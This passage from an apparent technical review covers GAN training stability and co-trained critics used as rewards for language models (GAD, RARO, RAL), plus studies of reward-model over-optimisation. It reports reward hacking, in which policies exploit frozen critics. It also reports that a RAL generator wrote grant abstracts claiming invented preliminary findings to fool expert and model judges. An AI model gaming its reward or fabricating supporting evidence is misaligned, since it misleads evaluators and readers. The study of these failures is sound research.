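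These negative results apply when the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator update, as is normal in practice. A Wasserstein GAN converges if its critic reaches its optimum before each generator update. Mescheder and colleagues also acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well on images, but they leave open why. They extended their convergence proof to the Wasserstein loss with zero-centred penalties, so the loss itself isn't the obstacle.

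### Spectral normalisation

A gradient penalty controls the critic's slope only at the points where the developer measures it. The method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) controls the slope everywhere by rescaling the critic's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the spectral norm σ(W) is the most that W can stretch any input. If three layers have norms of 3, 2 and 4, and the functions between them do not stretch anything, the score can change up to 24 times as fast as the input. Spectral normalisation replaces every W with W/σ(W), which lowers this limit to 1. Estimating σ(W) by repeated multiplication, known as power iteration, takes little compute, whereas a gradient penalty needs an extra forward and backward pass through the critic.

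Limiting the critic's slope mainly helps when the loss is flat. In the earlier example, where the reference is always 0 and the generator always outputs θ, an unrestricted ideal critic gave V = 0 at every θ except 0. If the critic's score can change no faster than its input, the highest V it can reach is −2 log(1 + e^(−|θ|/2)). This is −0.01 at θ = 10, −0.95 at θ = 1 and −1.39 at θ = 0.001, so the loss falls as the generator approaches the target.

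Spectral normalisation does not add damping, though. In the Dirac-GAN, it would turn ψ into ψ/|ψ|, which is always 1 or −1, so the critic could never become flat. A deep critic can still be flat around the reference data, but the normalisation does not make it flat there.

Miyato and colleagues also argue that spectral normalisation discourages a critic from relying on a single feature, which can be a shortcut. The older technique of weight normalisation fixes the sum of the squares of a layer's stretching factors. If the sum is 4, a layer with four factors can have 1, 1, 1 and 1, or 2, 0, 0 and 0. The second set makes the layer react more strongly in one direction, so training that rewards steepness tends to push the critic towards it, and the critic ends up judging outputs by a single feature. Spectral normalisation limits only the largest factor, so discarding the others doesn't make the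 critic steeper. On three image datasets, including ImageNet, they report images as good as or better than those from earlier stabilisation techniques. They also found that high learning rates could destabilise WGAN-GP, which they attribute to its dependence on the generator's current outputs.

### Separate learning rates

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives the critic and the generator separate learning rates. If the generator changes slowly enough, the critic can stay near its best response, and the generator then follows an accurate signal. The paper proves that training converges to a local equilibrium when both rates shrink over time and the generator's shrinks faster. The proof allows for the noise from training on small batches, unlike proofs that assume exact gradients.

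The proof assumes that the critic has a stable best response to every generator, and that this response changes smoothly as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN has no such response, because a steeper critic does better whenever θ is not 0. Separate learning rates do not stop the circling. If the critic's steps are r times as large as the generator's, the eigenvalues become ±a√r·i, so with r = 4 the pair rotates twice as fast as with equal rates.

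A faster critic does strengthen existing damping. With γ = 0.5 and equal learning rates, the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.43i. When the critic's rate is four times the generator's (r = 4), both eigenvalues are −1 and the rotation disappears. Heusel and colleagues suggest satisfying their assumption with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty on ψ² is the same as a gradient penalty. The proof also excludes networks built from ReLUs, the most common activation function, because their gradients change abruptly. Developers have to find the rates by experiment, and Heusel and colleagues note that a generator may disturb its critic very little even when the generator has the higher rate.

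### Optimistic and extragradient steps

Another approach leaves the losses alone and changes the step. In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) have each player use its last gradient to predict the next one. Each player takes twice the current step and subtracts the previous one. In the xy game this gives

x_new = x − 2ηy + ηy_old

y_new = y + 2ηx − ηx_old

Take η = 0.1 and suppose the players have just moved from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). An ordinary simultaneous step would take them to (0.99, 0.2), and their squared distance from equilibrium would rise from 1.01 to 1.0201. The optimistic step gives

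x_new = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.98

y_new = 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2

The squared distance falls to 1.0004. After 100 steps, optimistic players are about 40% closer to equilibrium than they started, while ordinary simultaneous players are 64% further away.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that with optimistic training, the latest weights converge in bilinear games, not just their average. *Interaction Matters* (2018) added that the distance to the solution shrinks exponentially when the matrix that couples the players is square and invertible. In a small test, Daskalakis and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN to learn the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution. Ordinary training cycled around the answer. A gradient penalty, momentum and extra critic updates narrowed the cycle but did not end it. Optimistic training converged, even with noisy gradients if the batches were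 reasonably large. Daskalakis and colleagues also report better results on simulated DNA sequences and, with an optimistic version of the Adam optimiser, on CIFAR-10.

Extragradient, a method from the 1970s, tests the next position instead of predicting it. Each player takes a trial step, computes its gradient there, then goes back and uses that gradient for the real step. From (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1) and the real step to (0.99, 0.1), so the squared distance to the equilibrium at (0, 0) falls from 1 to 0.9901. Each update requires two gradient computations, and Gidel and colleagues avoided one of them by reusing an old gradient for the trial step. They distinguish extragradient from unrolling, which simulates several future critic updates to estimate the generator's true objective.

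*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) shows that the latest weights converge in "coherent" problems, a broader class than bilinear games. These are roughly the problems in which the players' gradients never lead away from a solution. Nobody has shown that a GAN made of deep networks belongs to this class.

### Averaging the weights

A developer can also let the players circle and keep a running average of the generator's weights. A common version updates the average after each step to β times its old value plus (1 − β) times the current weights. In the xy game with η = 0.1 and β = 0.99, the average circles the equilibrium at about a tenth of the players' distance from it, once the influence of the starting point has faded. The players keep circling as before, so averaging improves the generator the developer saves but not the critic's training signal.

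The theory behind averaging depends on the shape of the losses. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* argues that averaging brings no tangible benefit when the game lacks the equivalent of convexity, and Daskalakis and colleagues reject it for deep networks on similar grounds. Gidel and colleagues, however, note that other teams had already averaged the weights of image GANs successfully, and they offer a motivation for doing so.

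### Two tests on images

Most comparisons of image generators use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. The Inception image classifier converts reference and generated images into lists of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in mean and spread, so a lower score is better. FID detects missing kinds of image, but a generator that had memorised its training data would score perfectly.

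In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven GAN losses using nearly identical networks. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then retrained the best one 50 times from different random starts. The table gives the average FID, excluding outlier runs.

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
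| Original, generator minimises log(1 − D) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Original, generator maximises log D | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares (LSGAN) | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein with clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| Original with a penalty towards slope 1 (DRAGAN) | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| Critic that reconstructs images (BEGAN) | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

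WGAN-GP is the best of the seven on faces and the worst on MNIST. Lucic and colleagues conclude that no loss consistently beats the original with a generator that maximises log D, and that tuning and computing budget matter more than the choice of loss. All the losses were extremely sensitive to their settings. The clipped Wasserstein GAN did a little better than that conclusion suggests. Its average score is lower, and therefore better, than the original's on all four datasets, although the gap on MNIST is well within the noise. But good settings for the original loss carried over more reliably from one dataset to another.

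The comparison provides little evidence about most of the remedies above, because both networks always had the same learning rate and none of the seven entries used spectral normalisation or a zero-centred penalty. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) later studied such techniques in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, which still describes GAN training as notoriously challenging and dependent on tuning and "tricks".

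Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, claim that most of those tricks are unnecessary with the right loss. Their R3GAN scores a generated image relative to a real one (Ye and colleagues later used the same form of loss for language models) and adds both the R1 and R2 penalties. They tested the parts of this loss on StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the original and the relative loss, and for the relative loss no γ between 0.1 and 100 prevented it. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable under both losses, but the original loss produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds and the relative loss produced all of them.

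In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, changed it in steps, and trained each version on 5 million images of faces. StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52. Removing its special features raised this to 12.46, adding the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and switching to modern network designs lowered it to 7.05. So the loss accounts for only about 0.8 of the 5.4-point recovery. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss's stability made the better networks usable, but none of these versions combines those networks with the old loss.

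With full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces at 256 × 256 pixels, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, it scored 2.09 with a single pass, against 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes. StyleGAN-XL scored 1.52, better than both, but its critic uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, as FID does. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such critics improve FID without improving images in human comparisons. They had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

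### Outside the proofs

The proof that R1 is enough covers only pairs that start near equilibrium, so R1's failure on StackedMNIST does not contradict it. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty on the critic's slope at real images hardly affects its slope at generated ones. In the failed runs, the slope at generated images exploded. R2 penalizes that slope directly, but the evidence that this works is experimental, because Huang and colleagues' proof also covers only pairs that start near equilibrium. R1 alone is sometimes enough in practice, as the stripped version of StyleGAN2 trained stably with it.

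Mescheder and colleagues did not analyze generators that cannot match the reference distribution or the effect of training on a finite sample, leaving both to future work. When no setting of the generator's weights matches the data, a capable critic can always find some difference, so it need not become flat, and the calculation above no longer describes the point where training might settle. A small language model learning from a much larger one is probably in this position from the start.

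### Few-step video generators

Adversarial training now often begins with a generator that already works. According to *One-Forcing* (2026), recent methods use adversarial losses to refine diffusion models after their main training, so they can produce an image or video in one or a few steps instead of dozens. Such a generator starts much closer to the reference data than one with random weights. The local proofs describe training that starts close to the reference data, but nobody has shown that these generators start close enough for those proofs to apply.

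Stability is still a problem for critics with billions of parameters. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes its critic, which is this large, as "prone to collapse" and applies a form of R1 at every critic update. The exact penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, so the developers approximate it by adding slight noise to a real video and penalising the squared change in the critic's score. For small noise with standard deviation s, the squared change averages about s²|∇D|², so penalising it limits the same slope as R1.

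*SeedVR2* (2025), which restores degraded video in one step, adds the matching approximation of R2 and gives each penalty a weight of 1,000, against 1 for the adversarial loss. The imbalance is smaller than these weights suggest. If s were 0.1, a weight of 1,000 on the change in score would amount to a weight of 10 on the squared slope. Its developers also reduced the sampling steps gradually, from 64 to one, because going straight to adversarial training could damage the model's ability to restore video. They saw no mode collapse, which they credit partly to the task, since the degraded video already determines much of the output.

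## Can a co-trained critic be a language model's only reward?

Three methods published since November 2025 use a co-trained critic as a language model's only source of reward. Their results range from matching a verifier to barely improving the model. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether the critic can check an answer or only recognise its style.

### GAD: answering like a teacher

In Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), Ye and colleagues trained a student model on the answers of a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They made three passes through these data. In the first, a warm-up, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers token by token (supervised fine-tuning), while the discriminator learned to tell the two models' answers apart. In the other two passes, the student wrote eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator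 scored them, and GRPO updated the student using the scores. The discriminator then trained on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's.

The main baseline was a student trained only with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o graded all the students' answers by comparing them with its own. On the main test set of 500 chat prompts, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored as follows.

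| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is about 1.5 points for the Qwen students and about half a point for the Llama students. The largest student slightly outscored its teacher, but it had started only 1.7 points behind. GAD looks better on three other sets of prompts, where it improved every student, while supervised fine-tuning helped little and sometimes made them worse. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers. In almost every comparison, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

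Part of the gain may come from longer answers. The 14B student's answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after GAD, while the teacher's averaged 329. All five GAD students wrote longer answers than the teacher on this test set, even though they were rewarded for resembling it. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to report, considering only those with acceptable answer lengths.

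The GAD student scored higher than the fine-tuned 14B student even though it shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher, so its advantage did not come from copying the teacher's phrasing more closely. A toy experiment suggests why the two methods differ. The teacher was a distribution with several peaks over ten outputs, and the student could form only one peak. Supervised fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on a part of the teacher's distribution that the student could match.

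### GAD as a baseline

Ma and colleagues re-ran GAD to compare it with a modified version that keeps some of the student's older answers in the discriminator's training data. They trained a 7B Qwen student and an 8B Llama student with the same teacher, and scored them on four chat benchmarks using three language-model judges. The modified version beat the undistilled students by 1.7 to 5.3 points and plain GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, so plain GAD improved the students by less than the modified version did. Ye and colleagues had reported gains of 2.1 and 3.4 points for the same two students on their main test set, but the two papers used different sets of judges, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

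The re-run also shows instability that Ye and colleagues did not report. They describe GAD as stable over thousands of steps because the students' answers did not become excessively long. Ma and colleagues instead tracked the discriminator's accuracy on the student's newest answers. It fell below chance six times, meaning that the discriminator scored the student's answer above the teacher's more often than not.

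GAD did much worse in a test on competition mathematics. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* used a 4B Qwen3 model as the student and GPT-5.2 as the teacher. GAD raised the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 24.2% to 27.5%, while the paper's own method raised it to 65.0%. In that method, the teacher compares its answers with the student's, writes a rubric of weighted criteria, and checks each student answer against it. On the other three mathematics benchmarks, GAD gained 2.4 to 7.0 points and the rubric method gained 21 to 38.

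In this comparison, the choice of grader mattered more than the use of rubrics. A baseline in which the teacher scored each answer directly reached 61.6%, so the rubrics added only 3.4 points. GAD's discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student, may learn to recognise GPT-5.2's layout and phrasing without being able to follow the mathematics. The developers of the rubric method ran the GAD baseline themselves, for a single pass through the data, which may understate GAD's performance, but training time alone probably doesn't explain a 37-point gap. On science questions, medical questions and instruction following, no method changed the student's score by more than 1.6 points.

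### RARO: comparing answers, with ties

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tried to teach reasoning from expert answers that don't include the expert's reasoning. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. Each GRPO step updates the shared weights on a batch that mixes the two roles, and half of the critic's comparisons use answers from earlier in training.

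The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the critic identifies the expert. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for identifying the expert, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. If the two answers are equally good, a critic that guesses will average 0.5, so it does better to declare a tie. It gains by picking an answer only when it has more than a 55% chance of being right. A policy that matches the expert then gets a steady 0.6, instead of 0 or 1 depending on the critic's guess. In training on mathematics problems, the share of ties settled at about 70% after roughly 150 steps.

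Cai and colleagues first tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four integers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. The policy was a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, which solved 2.0% of the test puzzles before training. RARO raised this to 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% for RLVR, which had a verifier. RARO's improvement was 94% of RLVR's, but it needed more training steps because the critic has to learn the task before its rewards are useful.

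DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, was harder.

| Policy | Before training | RARO | RLVR | RARO's share of RLVR's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 29.6% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 39.4% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.2% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |

RARO beat every verifier-free baseline at all three model sizes, but it captured only 55% to 60% of RLVR's gain. The difference from Countdown is consistent with DeepMath answers being harder to check. Anyone can check a Countdown expression by calculating whether it equals 24. On DeepMath, a correct policy answer usually matches the expert's, so the critic's best response is to call a tie. When the two answers differ, the critic may have to solve the problem to tell which is right, and it is no better at mathematics than the policy because they are the same model.

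The critic remained useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7B policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick a winner through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% for a single answer to 68.4% for the winner. All 16 answers came from the same policy and were judged by the final critic, so scores did not need to be comparable across stages of training.

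For poetry, Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a short prompt for each one. GPT-5 also judged the results, with no human readers involved. It preferred the 7B policy's poems to the originals in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 1.2% before training and 5.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

The poetry run was also unstable. The rewards of the policy and the critic oscillated, as did the policy's score on validation prompts, although that score trended upward overall. Both rewards were stable on Countdown and DeepMath. Cai and colleagues suggest that the critic may overfit to temporary quirks of the policy's poems, or that many styles may be equally good, leaving the critic with no fixed standard. They also warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, so its judgment of a poem could depend heavily on the stage at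 which it judges it.

### RAL: a judge of any size

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) introduced Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which again uses separate language models as generator and critic, so that the critic can be larger. The generator reasons and then answers. The critic, or judge, sees the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning, and must reply with one letter, A for "reference" or B for "generated". The generator's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to A. The judge trains as an ordinary classifier on both kinds of answer, and the generator trains with GRPO. An answer in the wrong format gets zero reward and isn't shown to the judge. RAL pauses the judge's training when its recent accuracy gets too high.

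Unlike RARO's critic, the judge scores a generated answer without access to the reference answer. It can still replace a verifier in principle when a task has exactly one correct answer. Suppose the reference is always correct and the generator answers a prompt correctly with probability a. The ideal discriminator's score, p/(p + q), is then 1/(1 + a) for the correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. The correct answer scores 0.8 when a = 0.25 and 0.53 when a = 0.9. GRPO standardises the scores, which gives the same advantages as a verifier's 1 and 0, so the score's dependence on the current generator doesn't affect the policy here.

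Bou and colleagues used three tasks of this general kind. They withheld the verifier from RAL and used it only to measure the results. The generator had to multiply two four-digit numbers, complete a Python file with an arithmetic expression that reaches a target (Countdown-Code), or convert SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a chemical formula. All the models were Qwen3 models. The table gives accuracy for multiplication and SMILES, and average reward for Countdown-Code, where a valid file with a failing solution earns 0.2.

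| Task | Generator | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR | RAL, judge as large as the generator | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| SMILES to formula | 8B | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

On multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the generator improved. The formula predicts this, because even an ideal judge cannot tell a correct product from the reference. If the generator were right 95% of the time, an ideal judge's accuracy would be only 52.5%. The actual judge's scores still correlated with how close the generator's answers were to the truth.

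Countdown-Code fits the formula less neatly because many expressions can reach the same target. The references came from GPT-5.5, so an ideal discriminator would give a low score to a correct expression that GPT-5.5 rarely writes. The judge's accuracy stayed above chance throughout, and Bou and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the generator's correct expressions differed from GPT-5.5's. The generator still learned to solve the task.

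### Does RAL match a verifier?

Bou and colleagues conclude that RAL matches RLVR when the judge is capable enough and training lasts long enough. Their results on multiplication and Countdown-Code support this but don't establish that RAL is better. RAL leads by 1.1 and 2.0 points, respectively, while the 95% intervals around each result are about ±1.7 and ±2.4 points. Those intervals are roughly what a test set of 800 problems would produce by itself, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

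Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the baselines to see whether extra training would close the gap. On multiplication, RAL with the larger judges had nearly caught up after 2,000 steps and closed the gap by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, RAL with the 32B judge took 4,000 steps to overtake RLVR. These results show that a model trained with the learned reward can eventually match one trained with the verifier for fewer steps, but not how well RLVR would have done with the same number of steps.

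For every method, Bou and colleagues reported the best accuracy that any checkpoint achieved on the held-out problems, which favours longer runs because they offer more checkpoints to choose from. For multiplication, they tested every 250 steps, or 12 times in 3,000 steps. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 94% throughout and the errors in the 12 measurements were independent, the best measurement would be about 95.4% on average. The baselines benefited from this selection too, but a lead of 1.1 points is smaller than that 1.4-point increase.

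On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the judge also did not have to infer from examples alone what makes an answer correct, because its prompt helped. The multiplication prompt described the reference class as "exact-product reference", and the Countdown-Code prompt listed the rules for a valid solution, including that it must use every number once and reach the target. On SMILES, the prompt gave only the task, and RAL still worked.

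RAL's lead on SMILES, 13.7 points with the 32B judge, is too large for the choice of checkpoint to explain. Bou and colleagues suggest the lead may come from groups in which all eight answers are wrong. If a generator solves a problem one time in ten, 43% of its groups will be like this. A verifier gives every answer in such a group the same score, while a learned judge can score a near miss above a wild guess. The judges' scores tracked how many atoms an answer got wrong, and RAL produced useful score differences in many more groups than the verifier did.

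Another of their results suggests that near misses are not the whole explanation. When they multiplied the judge's score by the verifier's result, every wrong answer still earned zero, but accuracy rose from 67.9% to 77.6%. Because each molecule has only one correct formula, this product should give GRPO almost the same advantages as the verifier alone. Some of that 10-point difference may therefore be variation between training runs, as may some of RAL's lead.

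Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference formulas beat both rewards on this task, reaching 94.5% compared with RAL's 81.6%. But it reached only 0.5% on multiplication, probably because a model that writes the product straight away has no room for intermediate steps. RAL's clearest use is for tasks like multiplication, where good final answers are available but the model must work out its own reasoning.

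### How large must the judge be?

When the judge was the same size as the generator, RAL scored 7.7 points below RLVR on multiplication and 14 points below it on Countdown-Code. On multiplication, 1.7B and 4B judges closed the gap for a 0.6B generator. On Countdown-Code, training with the smaller judges stalled or got worse, a 14B judge came close to RLVR, and only the 32B judge, about 19 times the size of the generator, beat it. The larger judges' scores also correlated more strongly with how far an answer was from the target.

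One reason may be that RAL's judge must reply with a single letter, without writing out any working. It has to check a product or an expression in one pass through the network, and a larger network can do more in one pass. A larger judge adds compute only during training, since developers can discard it afterwards. But with a larger judge, the comparison with RLVR is between a program that gives exact answers using little compute and a model with many times the generator's knowledge. Bou and colleagues did not test the same large judges without adversarial training on these three tasks, so the results do not show how much of the judges' ability came from the references and how much they already had.

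A larger critic did not help GAD. When Ye and colleagues replaced the 3B student's 3B discriminator with a 7B one, the student's score on the main test set fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7B student, a 14B discriminator lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. They conclude that the two models should be evenly matched. Chat answers contain many superficial cues, which a larger discriminator may find sooner, whereas a bare number or formula has few cues besides its correctness. RAL's rule for pausing a judge that is too accurate may also keep large judges useful. Neither paper tested these explanations separately.

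### Sawtooth curves

Bou and colleagues then tested RAL on open-ended writing. They asked an 8B generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, and trained a 14B judge on 5,000 biomedical abstracts. The rewards oscillated, and the generator learned to write almost exclusively about biomedicine. The variety of its abstracts fell, then recovered to about its original level. With a frozen judge, the generator instead settled on a single off-topic theme.

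During this run, the generator's reward and the judge's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. The reward rose when the generator found outputs that fooled the judge, and fell once the judge learned to recognise them. This resembles the circling in the xy game, where the players never get closer to the equilibrium. But Bou and colleagues see their sawtooth as a curriculum in which each cycle removes one difference between the generated and reference texts.

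Bou and colleagues examined this further in their largest experiment, in which a 32B generator wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a 235B judge scored them. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but it stayed high on older ones mixed into its training data, so the generator could not fool the judge again by returning to a recent trick. However, the older abstracts came from only the last 500 training steps, so this does not rule out a slower cycle.

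Outside evaluators provide better evidence of progress. Five other language models compared each generated abstract with a real one, and the average rate at which the generated abstracts fooled them rose from at most 4% before training to about 35% at the end. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this rate dropped and recovered several times, so the quality of the final generator depended partly on when they stopped training.

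### What a fooled expert shows

Of the three papers' tests, the grant experiment is the closest to what these methods are meant for, because no program can verify a grant abstract. The generator received only a proposal's title. The reference abstracts came from real NIH projects from the 2026 financial year, and about 20,000 of them were used for training. Bou and colleagues showed evaluators the title with one real and one generated abstract, and asked which was generated. An evaluator who could not tell them apart would be fooled half the time.

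| Source of the generated abstract | Fooling rate, human experts | Fooling rate, five language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The experts, who had or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field, could not distinguish RAL's abstracts from real ones, but they did nearly as badly with the untrained generator's abstracts. The margin of error on RAL's 55% is 9 points. If the untrained generator's 44% has a similar margin, the 11-point difference could be due to chance. The change in the language models' results is much clearer, but RAL's score of 35% with them means they still identified the generated abstract about two times in three.

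Neither group was judging whether the abstracts were true. One of the generated abstracts that fooled all five language models and most of the experts was for a project on restoring aged bone marrow. It claims that the applicants discovered that a protein called Zfp335 is critical to young blood stem cells, and that their preliminary data show it is defective in old ones. Another reports that a new nanomedicine worked better in mice than the most advanced drug candidate for acute kidney injury. The generator was given only a title for each abstract and had no experimental data to support these claims. The real abstracts for these two titles describe different projects.

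RAL's reward encourages such claims. Successful proposals often report preliminary results, so an abstract that includes some looks more like the references and gets a higher score, whether or not anyone did the experiments. Bou and colleagues noticed that later abstracts made more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on "purported preliminary findings". The writing may really have improved, but the findings are still unsupported. The judge cannot check them because it receives only a title and an abstract, and the experts had no way to check them either. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the generator and the judge real research results in future work, which would at least let the judge detect when an abstract contradicts them.

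## Should the critic be frozen, retrained or tied to a verifier?

A frozen critic keeps the same scoring scale throughout training, but nothing corrects its errors. The policy can learn to exploit them and earn a high reward without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. A co-trained critic can learn to reject outputs it wrongly scored highly, but its scale changes during training. Where a verifier exists, developers can use it to label the critic's new training data or to supply part of the reward.

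### Over-optimising a frozen critic

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how badly a policy can go wrong when it is optimised against a frozen reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against a frozen proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

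They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely follows

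R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 gives only 1.16, so the extra search makes the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls, but over much larger KL divergences.

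Random errors in the proxy would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold score keeps rising, but half as fast as the proxy score. A falling gold score means the proxy's errors are more harmful than this, for example because they are larger on the unusual outputs that optimisation finds.

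Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising the policy's KL divergence, as GRPO does, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a rule for how the amount of training data matters, which the earlier experiments had not pinned down. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

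√(min(log M, K))

Their model treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the achievable gain grows very slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving the policy further risks over-optimisation without making a larger gain possible.

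The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in tests with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B and up to 300,000 comparisons. The tests used best-of-n and a method that reweights the policy's outputs, so they don't show whether the rule holds for a full GRPO run. The theory also assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on the answers' gold scores. Retraining a critic on the policy's latest outputs breaks this assumption, because earlier rewards have shaped those outputs. The ceiling therefore applies to frozen critics but not necessarily to co-trained ones.

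### A frozen judge of research abstracts

Bou and colleagues compared a frozen judge with RAL's co-trained judge in their experiment on biomedical abstracts. The frozen judge was Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It was given a generated abstract and a real one and had to pick the real one. The generator earned 1 if Haiku chose wrongly and 0 otherwise. Haiku's prompt also stated that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

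The generator's reward rose steadily, but its abstracts became less varied and did not become biomedical. After 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. They used different wording and reported different measurements, so a check for repeated text would have missed the collapse. When the judge was trained alongside the generator, the abstracts ended up varied and on topic.

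The density ratio suggests why a co-trained discriminator would discourage this kind of collapse. Haiku scores each abstract without seeing the generator's other output, so a theme that scores well once can score well every time. A co-trained discriminator's ideal score for a theme depends on how common the theme has become. If one reference abstract in a thousand were about oysters, a generator that wrote about them equally rarely would score 0.5 on that theme. If 98% of its abstracts were about oysters, the score would drop to about 0.001.

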